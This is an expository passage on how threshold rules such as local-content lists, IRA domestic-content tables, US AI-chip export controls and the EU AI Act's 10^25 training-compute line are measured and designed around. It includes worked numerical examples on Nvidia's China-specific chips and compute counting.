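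Of the six manufacturers that had lost their accreditation, only Acciona had returned by the time of the ministry's study. Vestas had agreed on a plan to comply by late 2015, and Siemens had not decided whether to remain in Brazil. A wind farm in the state of Sergipe had avoided the bank's conditions by using Chinese finance to buy Chinese turbines.

The effect on prices is unclear. People interviewed by the industry ministry said that turbines had become more expensive in the short term, but the exchange rate explained part of the increase. Imported steel plate cost 30% less than plate from Usiminas, the only Brazilian supplier. If Brazilian plate costs $100 and imported plate $70, the required mix of 70% Brazilian and 30% imported costs $91, 30% more than importing all of it.

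Brazil also had only one producer of the resin for blades and one of the glass-fibre fabric. If a list requires a part that only one local company makes, that company can charge more for it. Manufacturers asked the government for safeguards against abusive prices.

Araújo and Willcox report that turbine costs later fell, and that auction prices for wind power reached a record low in December 2017. Turbine prices were also falling in the rest of the world, so we can infer little from these declines about the cost of the list.

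Brazil still got modern turbines of ordinary size under the list. New ones averaged about 2 megawatts, compared with 1.9 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 2.7 in Germany. But BNDES approved each model separately, so manufacturers had to repeat the process for each new design. Evwind's *Wind power in Brazil* reports that the Spanish manufacturer Gamesa got one new model approved within 18 months of its first order, apparently a good result.

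The most advanced work mostly stayed abroad. In 2014 no company in Brazil made gearboxes, control systems or main bearings for turbines. By 2018 the country had only one turbine maker of its own, WEG, and its market share was very small. Araújo and Willcox call this the most critical aspect of the policy's record.

BNDES nevertheless used the same approach for solar panels, and again dropped the index based on weight and value. According to Brasil Engenharia's *BNDES define condições de apoio a vencedores de leilão de energia solar*, it financed a larger share of a solar project when manufacturers made more components or carried out more production steps in Brazil. A manufacturer that missed one optional item therefore reduced its customers' financing but did not eliminate it.

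### American tax credits and costs that buyers could not see

The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offers a bonus to clean energy projects with enough American content. For a large solar farm, the bonus typically raises the tax credit from 30% of the investment to 40%, an extra $10 million on a $100 million project. All the structural steel and iron must be American, and so must a minimum percentage of the cost of manufactured products such as panels. JD Supra, a legal publisher, gives this minimum as 40% for projects begun in 2024 or earlier. The minimum rises in steps to 55% for later projects.

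The first guidance, from 2023, measured this percentage by what manufacturers spent directly on producing each item. Like the net cost formula, this left out the manufacturer's profit. But the developer claiming the credit needed cost figures that only its suppliers had. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Updates Safe Harbor Guidance for Bonus Energy Tax Credit* (2025) reports that suppliers were reluctant to give customers such sensitive information.

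In May 2024 the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) published tables that give each component a fixed percentage, based on estimates by the Department of Energy. They revised the tables in January 2025. A developer who uses them needs to know where a component was made, but not what it cost to make.

The tables are optional. A developer whose project fails under them can use actual costs instead if its suppliers will share the data, much as an exporter can choose the formula that its product passes. But a developer that uses the tables can't add parts to them. *Navigating the Domestic Content Requirements* (2025), a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes them as exclusive and exhaustive. An American part missing from the tables doesn't count, whereas under NAFTA's list of traced parts an unlisted foreign part counted as local.

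### One solar farm

In the IRS's revised notice, *Domestic Content Bonus Credit Amounts under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022* (2025), the panels of a ground-mounted solar farm that tracks the sun account for 65.8% of the total. The tracker that turns the panels accounts for 28.7%, and the inverter, which converts their output for the grid, accounts for 5.5%. The largest single items are the solar cells, at 38.0%, and the torque tube, the long steel tube that rotates the panels, at 11.0%.

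Each product also has a line for production, which covers the cost of making the finished product from its components. A developer can count it only if every listed component of that product is American or absent from the project. For the tracker, this line is worth 9.4%.

The table compares four ways to build the farm. In each case, the developer imports everything not mentioned, apart from the structural steel.

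| American items | Domestic percentage |
|---|---|
| Cells made from imported wafers, and torque tubes | 38.0 + 11.0 = 49.0% |
| Entire tracker, entire inverter and panel frames | 28.7 + 5.5 + 6.0 = 40.2% |
| The same, except for the tracker's dampers | 40.2 − 0.5 − 9.4 = 30.3% |
| Cells made from American wafers, and torque tubes | 51.6 + 8.6 = 60.2% |

The first two versions pass a 40% minimum, but only the last would pass at 55%. The second earns the bonus with no American cells. In the third, the developer loses nearly ten points by importing a damper worth half a point, because the tracker then gets no points for production. The tables fix the value of each part but treat production as all-or-nothing, as US Customs did with Honda's engines.

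The fixed lists also build in a form of roll-up. In the first version, the cells earn their full 38.0% even though the silicon wafers inside them are foreign. If the minimum is 40%, the developer has no reason to pay more for cells with American wafers.

The developer will look for the cheapest way to collect the points it needs. Every qualifying torque tube earns the same credit, whatever it costs to make, just as every foot of British film once did. The credit does at least require that the part be made in an American factory.

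The tables do prevent one kind of gaming. When the percentage depends on reported costs, a panel maker's foreign affiliates, like the pump company's affiliate in Japan, can raise it by charging less for their components. With the tables, lower prices don't change the percentage.

No one appears to have shown that firms were doing this before 2024, and the tables were introduced because developers could not get the cost data. The tables are therefore better evidence that fixed percentages reduce paperwork than that they reduce gaming. Someone still has to check whether a component came from an American factory, and a firm gains as much from a false statement of origin under a fixed percentage as under a reported cost.

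### How the percentages change

Default values go out of date as costs change. Crux's *IRS introduces new safe harbor for domestic content adder* calculates that American cells and torque tubes together earned 46.6% under the 2024 table and 49.0% under the revision eight months later. According to Thomson Reuters' *IRS updates guidance on domestic content bonus credit*, the Treasury said the new values were closer to market costs. The Treasury left the onshore wind table unchanged because government laboratories had found only minor cost changes.

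Developers may use the 2025 tables for projects that begin construction up to 90 days after the next guidance. They need this certainty because they order equipment long before a project is finished. But cost estimates from 2024 can therefore determine the credit for projects built years later.

Each line of a table also gives someone a reason to lobby. The 2024 table had no separate percentage for cells made from American wafers. After companies and others commented on it, the IRS added a column that raises the value of such cells from 38.0% to 51.6%. Because each column adds up to 100%, the other items in the new column are worth less, with a torque tube falling from 11.0% to 8.6%.

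The agency had a reasonable argument for the change. American wafers are much more expensive, so a single percentage for all cells gave too little credit to cells that were largely American and too much to other components. The Department of Energy had also improved its estimates by using data from three national laboratories instead of one. But it also interviewed manufacturers and developers, who had a financial stake in the answers.

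Small drafting decisions can matter too. On some rooftop systems, circuit boards perform two separate conversions of the current, which the revised table lists at 7.8% and 11.8%. An American board that does both earns 19.6%. That total may well reflect the board's real value, and it does not show that anyone lobbied improperly. Competitors can at least challenge a published percentage, whereas they would never see the figures if each company calculated its own.

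### A second use for the same tables

In July 2025 another law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, limited how much a project can depend on "prohibited foreign entities". These are mainly companies controlled by, or closely tied to, China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A project that exceeds the limit loses the main tax credit as well as the bonus.

The law measures this dependence with a cost ratio, which is the share of a project's total manufactured product costs that doesn't come from prohibited entities. A solar farm begun in 2026 needs a ratio of at least 40%, and the minimum later rises to 60%. Developers would again need cost data from their suppliers to calculate the ratio, so the law lets them use the 2025 domestic content tables until the Treasury publishes new ones. Guidance issued in 2026 explains how to apply those tables to the ratio.

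The same percentages now serve a different purpose. Suppose the solar farm's tracker and inverter are entirely American and come from companies with no prohibited ties, and that each panel and all its components come from one company in one country.

| Source of the panels | Domestic percentage | Foreign-entity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, made in China | 34.2% | 34.2% |
| South Korean company, made in South Korea | 34.2% | 100% |
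| Chinese-controlled company, made in the United States | 100% | 34.2% |

The domestic percentage depends on where the factory is, and the ratio on who controls it. If the project uses panels from South Korea, it keeps the main credit but misses the bonus. If it uses panels from the Chinese-controlled factory in the United States, it easily meets the domestic percentage but loses both the main credit and the bonus because its ratio is below 40%.

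Using the tables for the ratio saves developers the same paperwork, and again prevents them from improving the result by adjusting prices. But a fixed percentage can't show whether a company is a prohibited entity. If Chinese owners sold that American factory to independent investors, its panels could stop counting against the ratio without any change on the production line. If the new owners took control, the law would have worked as intended. If the old owners kept control through loans, licences or supply contracts, the sale would be gaming, and an auditor would need to see those agreements to detect it.

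## American chip export rules: limits on performance, numbers and shares

The US government has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. It first limited the speed of each chip, and later also limited how many chips a buyer could have. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded to each of the first two versions of the speed limits by selling chips in China that stayed under the new limits. These sales were lawful and public.

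### Fast chips with slower links

The first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Commerce Department, Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), required a company to get a licence to send a chip to China if the chip reached two limits at once. Officials would normally refuse the licence.

One limit was on arithmetic performance, measured as the trillions of operations a chip could perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. It applied at 4,800 and above. The other was on the speed of the chip's links to other chips, and applied at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and above.

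Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying speed by the number of bits puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and either way the result is 4,992. If a chip's modes gave different results, the highest one counted, whereas car exporters can choose whichever formula their product passes. The speeds came from the manufacturer's manuals and brochures, but the Bureau excluded "sparse" figures, which assume that the chip can skip some of the work and are twice as high for Nvidia's chips.

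The A100's link ran at exactly 600 GB/s, so officials probably set both limits to cover that chip. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a chip with a slow link spends more time waiting.

In November 2022 Nvidia confirmed that it was selling the A800, a version of its A100 for China with the same arithmetic speed and a 400 GB/s link. In 2023 it made the H800 from the newer H100 by cutting the link from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. A chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits for both arithmetic speed and link speed, so slowing the link was enough. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's clear test and customers could not program it to exceed the limit.

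The slower link was a real reduction, so whether this was gaming depends on how much it limited the chip's usefulness for training. The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its December 2024 technical report describes how its engineers arranged the work to reduce traffic between chips. This took extra effort, but V3 still competed with the leading American models of the time. Nvidia had cut the link speed by more than half, but the chip's usefulness for training had apparently fallen much less.

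### Total processing performance and density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link limit. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the change was meant to simplify calculations and make the controls more effective. In the announcement, officials said more directly that they had designed part of the new test to prevent workarounds.

The new rule kept the arithmetic measure and called it total processing performance (TPP). A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence no matter how slow its links were, which ended sales of the A800 and H800.

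A designer could get around a limit on TPP alone by dividing one fast chip into several slower ones, which the buyer could then reconnect. The Bureau therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. The rule uses both measures together for chips meant for data centres.

| TPP | Controls begin at a density of |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any density |
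| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | 3.2 |
| below 1,600 | no controls |

In the two middle bands, a company could ship a chip with a density below 5.92 after notifying the government, if officials did not object. Denser chips needed a licence.

The new test had more notches than the old one, and Nvidia soon had three more chips for China.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Closest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
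| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

Each chip was just under a different limit, much as American distributors in the 1930s registered almost exactly the footage of British film they needed.

The density test still had an effect. The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with much of its arithmetic capacity switched off. On a piece half that size, its density would have been 5.8 and the controls would have applied. Nvidia therefore had to use a full-sized piece of silicon for a slow chip. Enlarging the denominator this way means paying for more silicon, whereas a company can sometimes enlarge the denominator of a content percentage by moving costs in its books.

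Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that it was developing products for China that complied with the new rules and needed no licence. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, told a defence conference the next month that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit so that the chip could still do AI, she would control it the next day. Later that month she said that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, but not the most powerful ones.

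### What the H20 was good at

The 2023 rule had no limit on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its own memory. The H20 reads 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the much more powerful H100.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a finished model is answering questions. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), each stored in one byte. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory and perform about two operations per parameter.

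| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of the whole model per second | 57 | 48 |
| Tokens per second that its arithmetic could support | 2,100 | 14,100 |

With a single user, both chips spend most of their time waiting for memory, and the H20 is about 20% faster. With many users, a chip can read the model once to serve all of them, and arithmetic speed becomes the constraint at about 37 simultaneous requests on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. The calculation leaves out the memory each conversation takes up, which in practice limits how many requests a chip can combine. Training processes large amounts of text at once, so arithmetic speed usually matters more, and the H20's is less than a sixth of the H100's.

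The H20 was thus poor for training large models but good for running them. TPP was a reasonable proxy when officials worried mainly about training. It became a worse one as developers released models that reason at length before answering, because those models generate many more tokens when they run.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. Nvidia said officials had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company wrote off about $4.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the export controls had failed and had pushed Chinese customers toward domestic suppliers. In July officials said they would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China.

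### Limits drawn around existing chips

In January 2026 the Trump administration relaxed its policy on much faster chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider licence applications for China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The main beneficiary was Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has faster memory.

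The table compares Nvidia's chips with all three sets of limits. The link speeds are for Nvidia's own chip-to-chip connection. The 2022 rule also counted a chip's other connections, but those are too slow to change any result in the table.

| Chip | TPP | Link, GB/s | Memory, GB/s | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? | Over the 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | yes | yes | no |
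| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | no | yes | no |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | yes | yes | no |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | no | yes | no |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | no | no | no |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | yes | yes | no |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | yes | yes | yes |

A chip over the 2022 or 2023 limits needed a licence. The 2023 limits still decide which chips need a licence, and the 2026 limits affect only how officials treat the application.

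The new policy applies a lesson from the H20 by limiting memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic. Under its definitions, a company must count a connection to memory as memory bandwidth if it doesn't count that connection as part of the chip's link speed, which prevents the bandwidth from going uncounted.

Designing a chip around the limits is harder because the chip must have been on sale in the United States when the policy took effect, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The company must also explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch.

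AMD's MI325X, which the Bureau names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. This is not a sign of gaming, because AMD was already selling the chip and officials evidently fitted the limit to it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a Bureau press release that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Huang had made a similar argument. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. If so, the case-by-case review may have been a weaker check than the policy suggests.

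### Caps on countries and companies

Limits on chip speed don't restrict how many permitted chips a buyer can get. In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control quantities with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework put few limits on about 18 close allies and continued to bar most sales to China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes. Most other countries could import only a limited amount of computing power.

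The standard country cap was 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027, enough for about 49,900 H100s or 21,900 B200s. Under a cap of 50,000 chips, a country could have more than doubled its computing power by waiting to buy B200s instead of H100s. Setting the cap in TPP removed that advantage but did not account for memory bandwidth.

Small orders did not count toward the cap. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s. Many small buyers could together have imported far more than the cap, so the Bureau also required reports. According to JD Supra's summary, exporters had to notify the Bureau before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, and buyers had to report when they reached the yearly maximum.

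The framework also limited where large cloud companies could put their chips. A company based in the United States or a close ally could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and close allies, and could place no more than 7% in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

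The 25% limit counted only chips fast enough to need a licence under the strictest tier, and only those owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes customs regulations. A company therefore could not lower its foreign share by transferring chips to a subsidiary. But rented chips counted toward the owner's total rather than the renter's, so a company's foreign share under the rule could differ considerably from the foreign share of the computing it used.

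The amount of computing power a percentage limit allows also rises as the company grows. Suppose a company owns 1,000 million TPP and has 250 million of it, exactly 25%, in the restricted locations. To add 50 million there, it must add 150 million elsewhere, which brings the restricted share to 300 million out of 1,200 million. The framework therefore encouraged companies to build at home but set no fixed ceiling on what they built abroad, apart from the separate limits for individual countries.

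No one knows how companies would have responded, because the framework never took full effect. In May 2025 the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the framework, but the text stayed in the regulations. CustomsMobile's copy still included the 25% limit in August 2026. The Bureau formally removed most of the framework on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

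### Half of American sales

The January 2026 policy limits quantity in a different way. A company applying to export a chip to China or Macau must show that total exports of that chip to those destinations will not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts both amounts in TPP, from the chip's launch until the date of the application. Because every unit of a given chip has the same TPP, this gives the same result as counting chips.

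China can receive up to 0.5 million units if American customers have bought 1.0 million, and up to 0.7 million if they have bought 1.4 million. The higher cap lets China get 200,000 more chips although neither its military nor the chip has become less dangerous. China's maximum share of the two countries' combined purchases stays at one third.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the aim. A ratio suits the Bureau's stated aim of keeping a destination's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. It is much less suitable for keeping China below a certain level of capability, because American demand sets the cap. In the example, 0.5 million H200s would have a total TPP of about 7.9 billion, ten times the standard country cap in the framework of a year earlier.

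The cap is more generous because it counts all American sales since a chip's launch. Nvidia had been selling the H200 for well over a year when the policy appeared, so past American sales already supported a large allowance. That allowance will never shrink, even if American customers move to newer chips. The cap also gives a seller a reason to keep selling an old model at home, since every two American sales allow one more export. There is no evidence so far that any company has done this.

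On the other hand, the formula discourages companies from making special chips for China. The allowance is half of a chip's American sales, so it would be zero for a chip sold only in China, as Nvidia's H20 was.

Other conditions can stop exports before they reach the cap. The company must certify that its exports will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. It supplies the figures itself, much as a carmaker calculates its own regional content. The Bureau says it will routinely check them.

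Chips generally have to pass through the United States on their way to China. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that officials still refuse shipments to China from other countries by default. In the same week as the policy revision, President Trump put a 25% duty on imports of chips with similar specifications. A chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer therefore enters the United States for testing and apparently incurs the duty.

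Morrison Foerster's list of changes in November 2026 includes none to the 50% cap, so it was presumably still in force in December.

### Renting instead of buying

The 2023 rule had already covered chips sold to Chinese-owned data centres in other countries because, officials explained, Chinese companies could otherwise train their models there. But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a non-Chinese cloud company. The Bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

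This gap resembled India's exemption for thin-film solar panels. The rule covered buying chips, but renting computing power was a close substitute. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of the gap on 19 November 2026. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials said they wanted to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

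A company now needs a licence to supply controlled chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s) to customers headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already provided this much have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

What counts as one data centre or one customer again matters as much as the threshold. The rule adds together data centres that share work as a single system, because an operator could otherwise stay under the threshold by dividing the work among several buildings. It is less clear whether the rule also adds customers together. Morrison Foerster refers to computing provided to "companies" and Wiley to "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 2 million TPP in one data centre, their total is well over the threshold, but none of them exceeds it alone. The Bureau is taking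 comments until 19 January 2027 and could clarify the point.

### What counts as one chip

TPP avoids the need to decide what counts as a chip. Manufacturers cut silicon wafers into pieces called dies, then mount one or more dies with their memory in a package, and either the die or the package could be called a chip. Nvidia's H100 has one main die per package, so there was little difference between counting dies and counting packages. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, has two main dies per package, so counting dies gives twice the number.

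Nvidia at first counted each Blackwell package as one graphics processing unit (GPU). In March 2025 Huang said this had been a mistake and that the company would now count dies instead. Nvidia therefore named a planned cabinet with 72 two-die packages the Vera Rubin NVL144. By January 2026 it had gone back to counting packages and was calling the same product the NVL72.

Nvidia's name change would have altered the effect of a limit written in GPUs, although the company had no export limit to meet by making it. A cap of 72,000 GPUs would allow 1,000 of these cabinets if officials counted packages and 500 if they counted dies. The 50% cap avoids this problem because its numerator and denominator use the same unit.

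A chip count also treats slow and fast chips alike, as Britain's first film quota treated cheap and expensive footage alike. Researchers therefore often measure chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same performance. But the result depends on how they define performance.

| Chip | H100-equivalents by TPP | H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
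| H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| B200, per package | 2.27 | 2.39 |
| B200, per die | 1.14 | 1.19 |

A conversion works best for chips that no one has designed around it. For most of these chips the two columns are fairly close, but the H20's figure is eight times as high in the second column as in the first, because Nvidia designed the chip for a rule that limited arithmetic but not memory.

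The choice of metric matters for treaties that would restrict AI development. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing such treaties, four of which set computing thresholds. One would monitor any group of chips equal to 16 H100s. A site could stay below that threshold with up to 106 H20s if chips are compared by total processing performance (TPP), but with only 13 if they are compared by memory bandwidth.

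Two of the other proposals would require a licence starting at 10^17 or 10^18 operations per second. The number of chips needed to reach these thresholds depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Reaching 10^17 operations per second takes about 101 H100s at 16 bits and about 51 at 8 bits. Measuring in TPP or H100-equivalents avoids this ambiguity, as long as the treaty fixes the conversion method.

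Inspectors can also use H100-equivalents to estimate what a site would look like. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. A site with 1,000 has cooling much like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that no one is hiding the site and that its chips use as much power as H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a site with the same number of H100-equivalents becomes harder to spot.

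If better algorithms force a treaty to lower its threshold, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the first ability inspectors lose will be finding hidden sites. They think inspectors could still monitor known sites, and could still track new chips because so few factories make them.

All these limits depend on knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

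Smuggling makes the official counts less complete. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much larger figure, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news item *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, which would be roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents at about one kilowatt each. The two estimates cover different periods and may not count the same things, but even the lower one includes chips that would be missing from an exporter's figures for the 50% cap.

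## The European Union's 10^25 line: what counts as training compute

The European Union's AI Act applies to the finished model, whereas US export rules apply to chips before anyone has trained a model on them. The Act's main test is the number of operations used to train the model. If that number exceeds 10^25, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk.

The Act gives little detail on how to calculate that total. Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's website still offered the original July 2025 version in late August 2026.

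### Above the line and below it

Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses the number of operations used to train the model as a proxy.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission generally applies these duties to models that can produce language, or images or video from text, and were trained with more than 10^23 operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. They also lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models.

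A provider above the line can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission advises providers to submit test results or forecasts, along with details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. It does not accept safeguards as a reason for an exception, because the risks they are meant to contain still need ongoing management. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case and end if it accepts the argument, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

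The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after a panel of scientists alerts it. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the compute used and the kinds of input and output. A designated provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

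British officials could likewise make exceptions for cheap films after 1938, but a carmaker that misses its content minimum by one percentage point usually can't argue that the car is local anyway. Because the Commission can designate models below 10^25, a developer also gains less by finishing just under the line, if the Commission has the staff and evidence to use that power.

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure, or add benchmarks to it, through secondary legislation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI models in use, still lists the threshold as 10^25.

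### Which operations count

The Act's preamble counts computation meant to improve a model before deployment as training compute. It gives three examples: pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data; fine-tuning, which is later training on a smaller, selected set; and synthetic data generation, in which developers use models to produce data that they then train on.

The Commission considers a complete list of such activities impossible. Its general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what to include and what to exclude.

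| Activity | Counts? |
|---|---|
| Any training that changes the model's parameters | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public cannot access | yes, including data the developer discards |
| Training existing models that the developer merges or builds on | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | no |
| Evaluations and safety testing | no |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | no |
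| Training a separate model that teaches or grades this one | no |

The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. It excludes evaluations because they don't improve the model. It gives no reason for leaving out the training of separate teaching and grading models, but says the list may change as technology evolves.

Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to process the text and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Pre-training therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the line. The company also uses 4 × 10^24 operations to generate private synthetic data and train the model further, and does some work that doesn't count toward the threshold.

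| Activity | Operations (× 10^24) | Counts? | Total so far (× 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.3 | yes | 6.3 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2.5 | yes | 8.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other later training | 1.5 | yes | 10.3 |
| Safety tests | 0.3 | no | 10.3 |
| Failed experiments | 2.0 | no | 10.3 |

The total is 1.03 × 10^25, so the Act presumes systemic risk. The model would be 37% below the line if the law counted only pre-training and 26% above it if the law counted everything in the table. The choice of what to count therefore decides whether this model crosses the line, as roll-up can decide whether a car meets a content requirement.

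The compute used to generate synthetic data counts even if the developer discards the data. The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. All 100 count, because the developer had to generate them to find the ten. Suppose the company kept only a tenth of the synthetic data it generated. If only that tenth counted, the total would be 8.05 × 10^24 and the model would fall below the line.

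For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly changes the parameters. By that count, the example model's total is 7.8 × 10^24 operations, far more than the 10^23 that usually makes a model general-purpose. The same project therefore has two official totals, each for a different purpose.

The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of pre-training as work on the same model, and tells providers to monitor the total throughout the model's life. The count therefore continues after release and does not restart with each new version, although the preamble's phrase "prior to deployment" might suggest that it ends at release. If a company releases a model at 9 × 10^24 operations and later trains it with another 1.5 × 10^24, the model crosses the line.

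### Two ways to estimate, and a 30% margin

Providers can estimate the total from the model's design or from the hardware they used. The calculation above is the design method, in its simplest form:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This shortcut suits large language models that use all their parameters for every token. For other designs, the provider has to work out the operations in each pass through the model and multiply by the number of passes.

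The hardware method uses the formula

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed and U the average share of that speed they achieved. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the company used 3.54 million chip-hours for pre-training and its chips averaged 50% of their peak, the result is again 6.3 × 10^24.

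The utilisation figure is the hardest of these to check from outside, whereas the number of chips and hours should appear in rental bills or equipment logs. If the company assumed 40% utilisation instead of 50%, its estimate for pre-training would fall to 5.0 × 10^24 and its total to 9.0 × 10^24, below the line.

Unlike US export rules, the EU threshold counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer who uses 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic on the same chips can therefore reach it in about half the time.

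The Commission accepts any method if the provider believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. For a reported total of 1.03 × 10^25, the range is about 7.2 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 has a range that includes the threshold, so two honest providers with identical models could produce estimates on opposite sides of it. Providers still compare their best estimate with the threshold, rather than the low end of its range, and the Commission expects them to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

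Heim and Koessler described compute growing fourfold each year. At that rate, the largest models would pass through this uncertain zone in about five months, but smaller developers' models will keep reaching it after that.

No European technical standard settles the question either. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a guide to the law's timetable, by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It pointed companies to a voluntary code of practice instead.

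### When a provider must notify

Because providers plan large training runs well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before pre-training begins. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that the model will pass that line. If the first estimate is below the line, the provider should keep monitoring actual and expected compute use.

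The notification must describe the method and give the total to two significant figures. The example company's total rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, although the unrounded figure is above the line. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider.

This timing is an advantage over most content rules. A trade official usually examines a car's regional content after the importer has claimed the lower tariff. An AI regulator can discuss the compute count with the developer before the training run starts, when a disagreement about what to include is much easier to settle.

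### The one-third rule for modified models

The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

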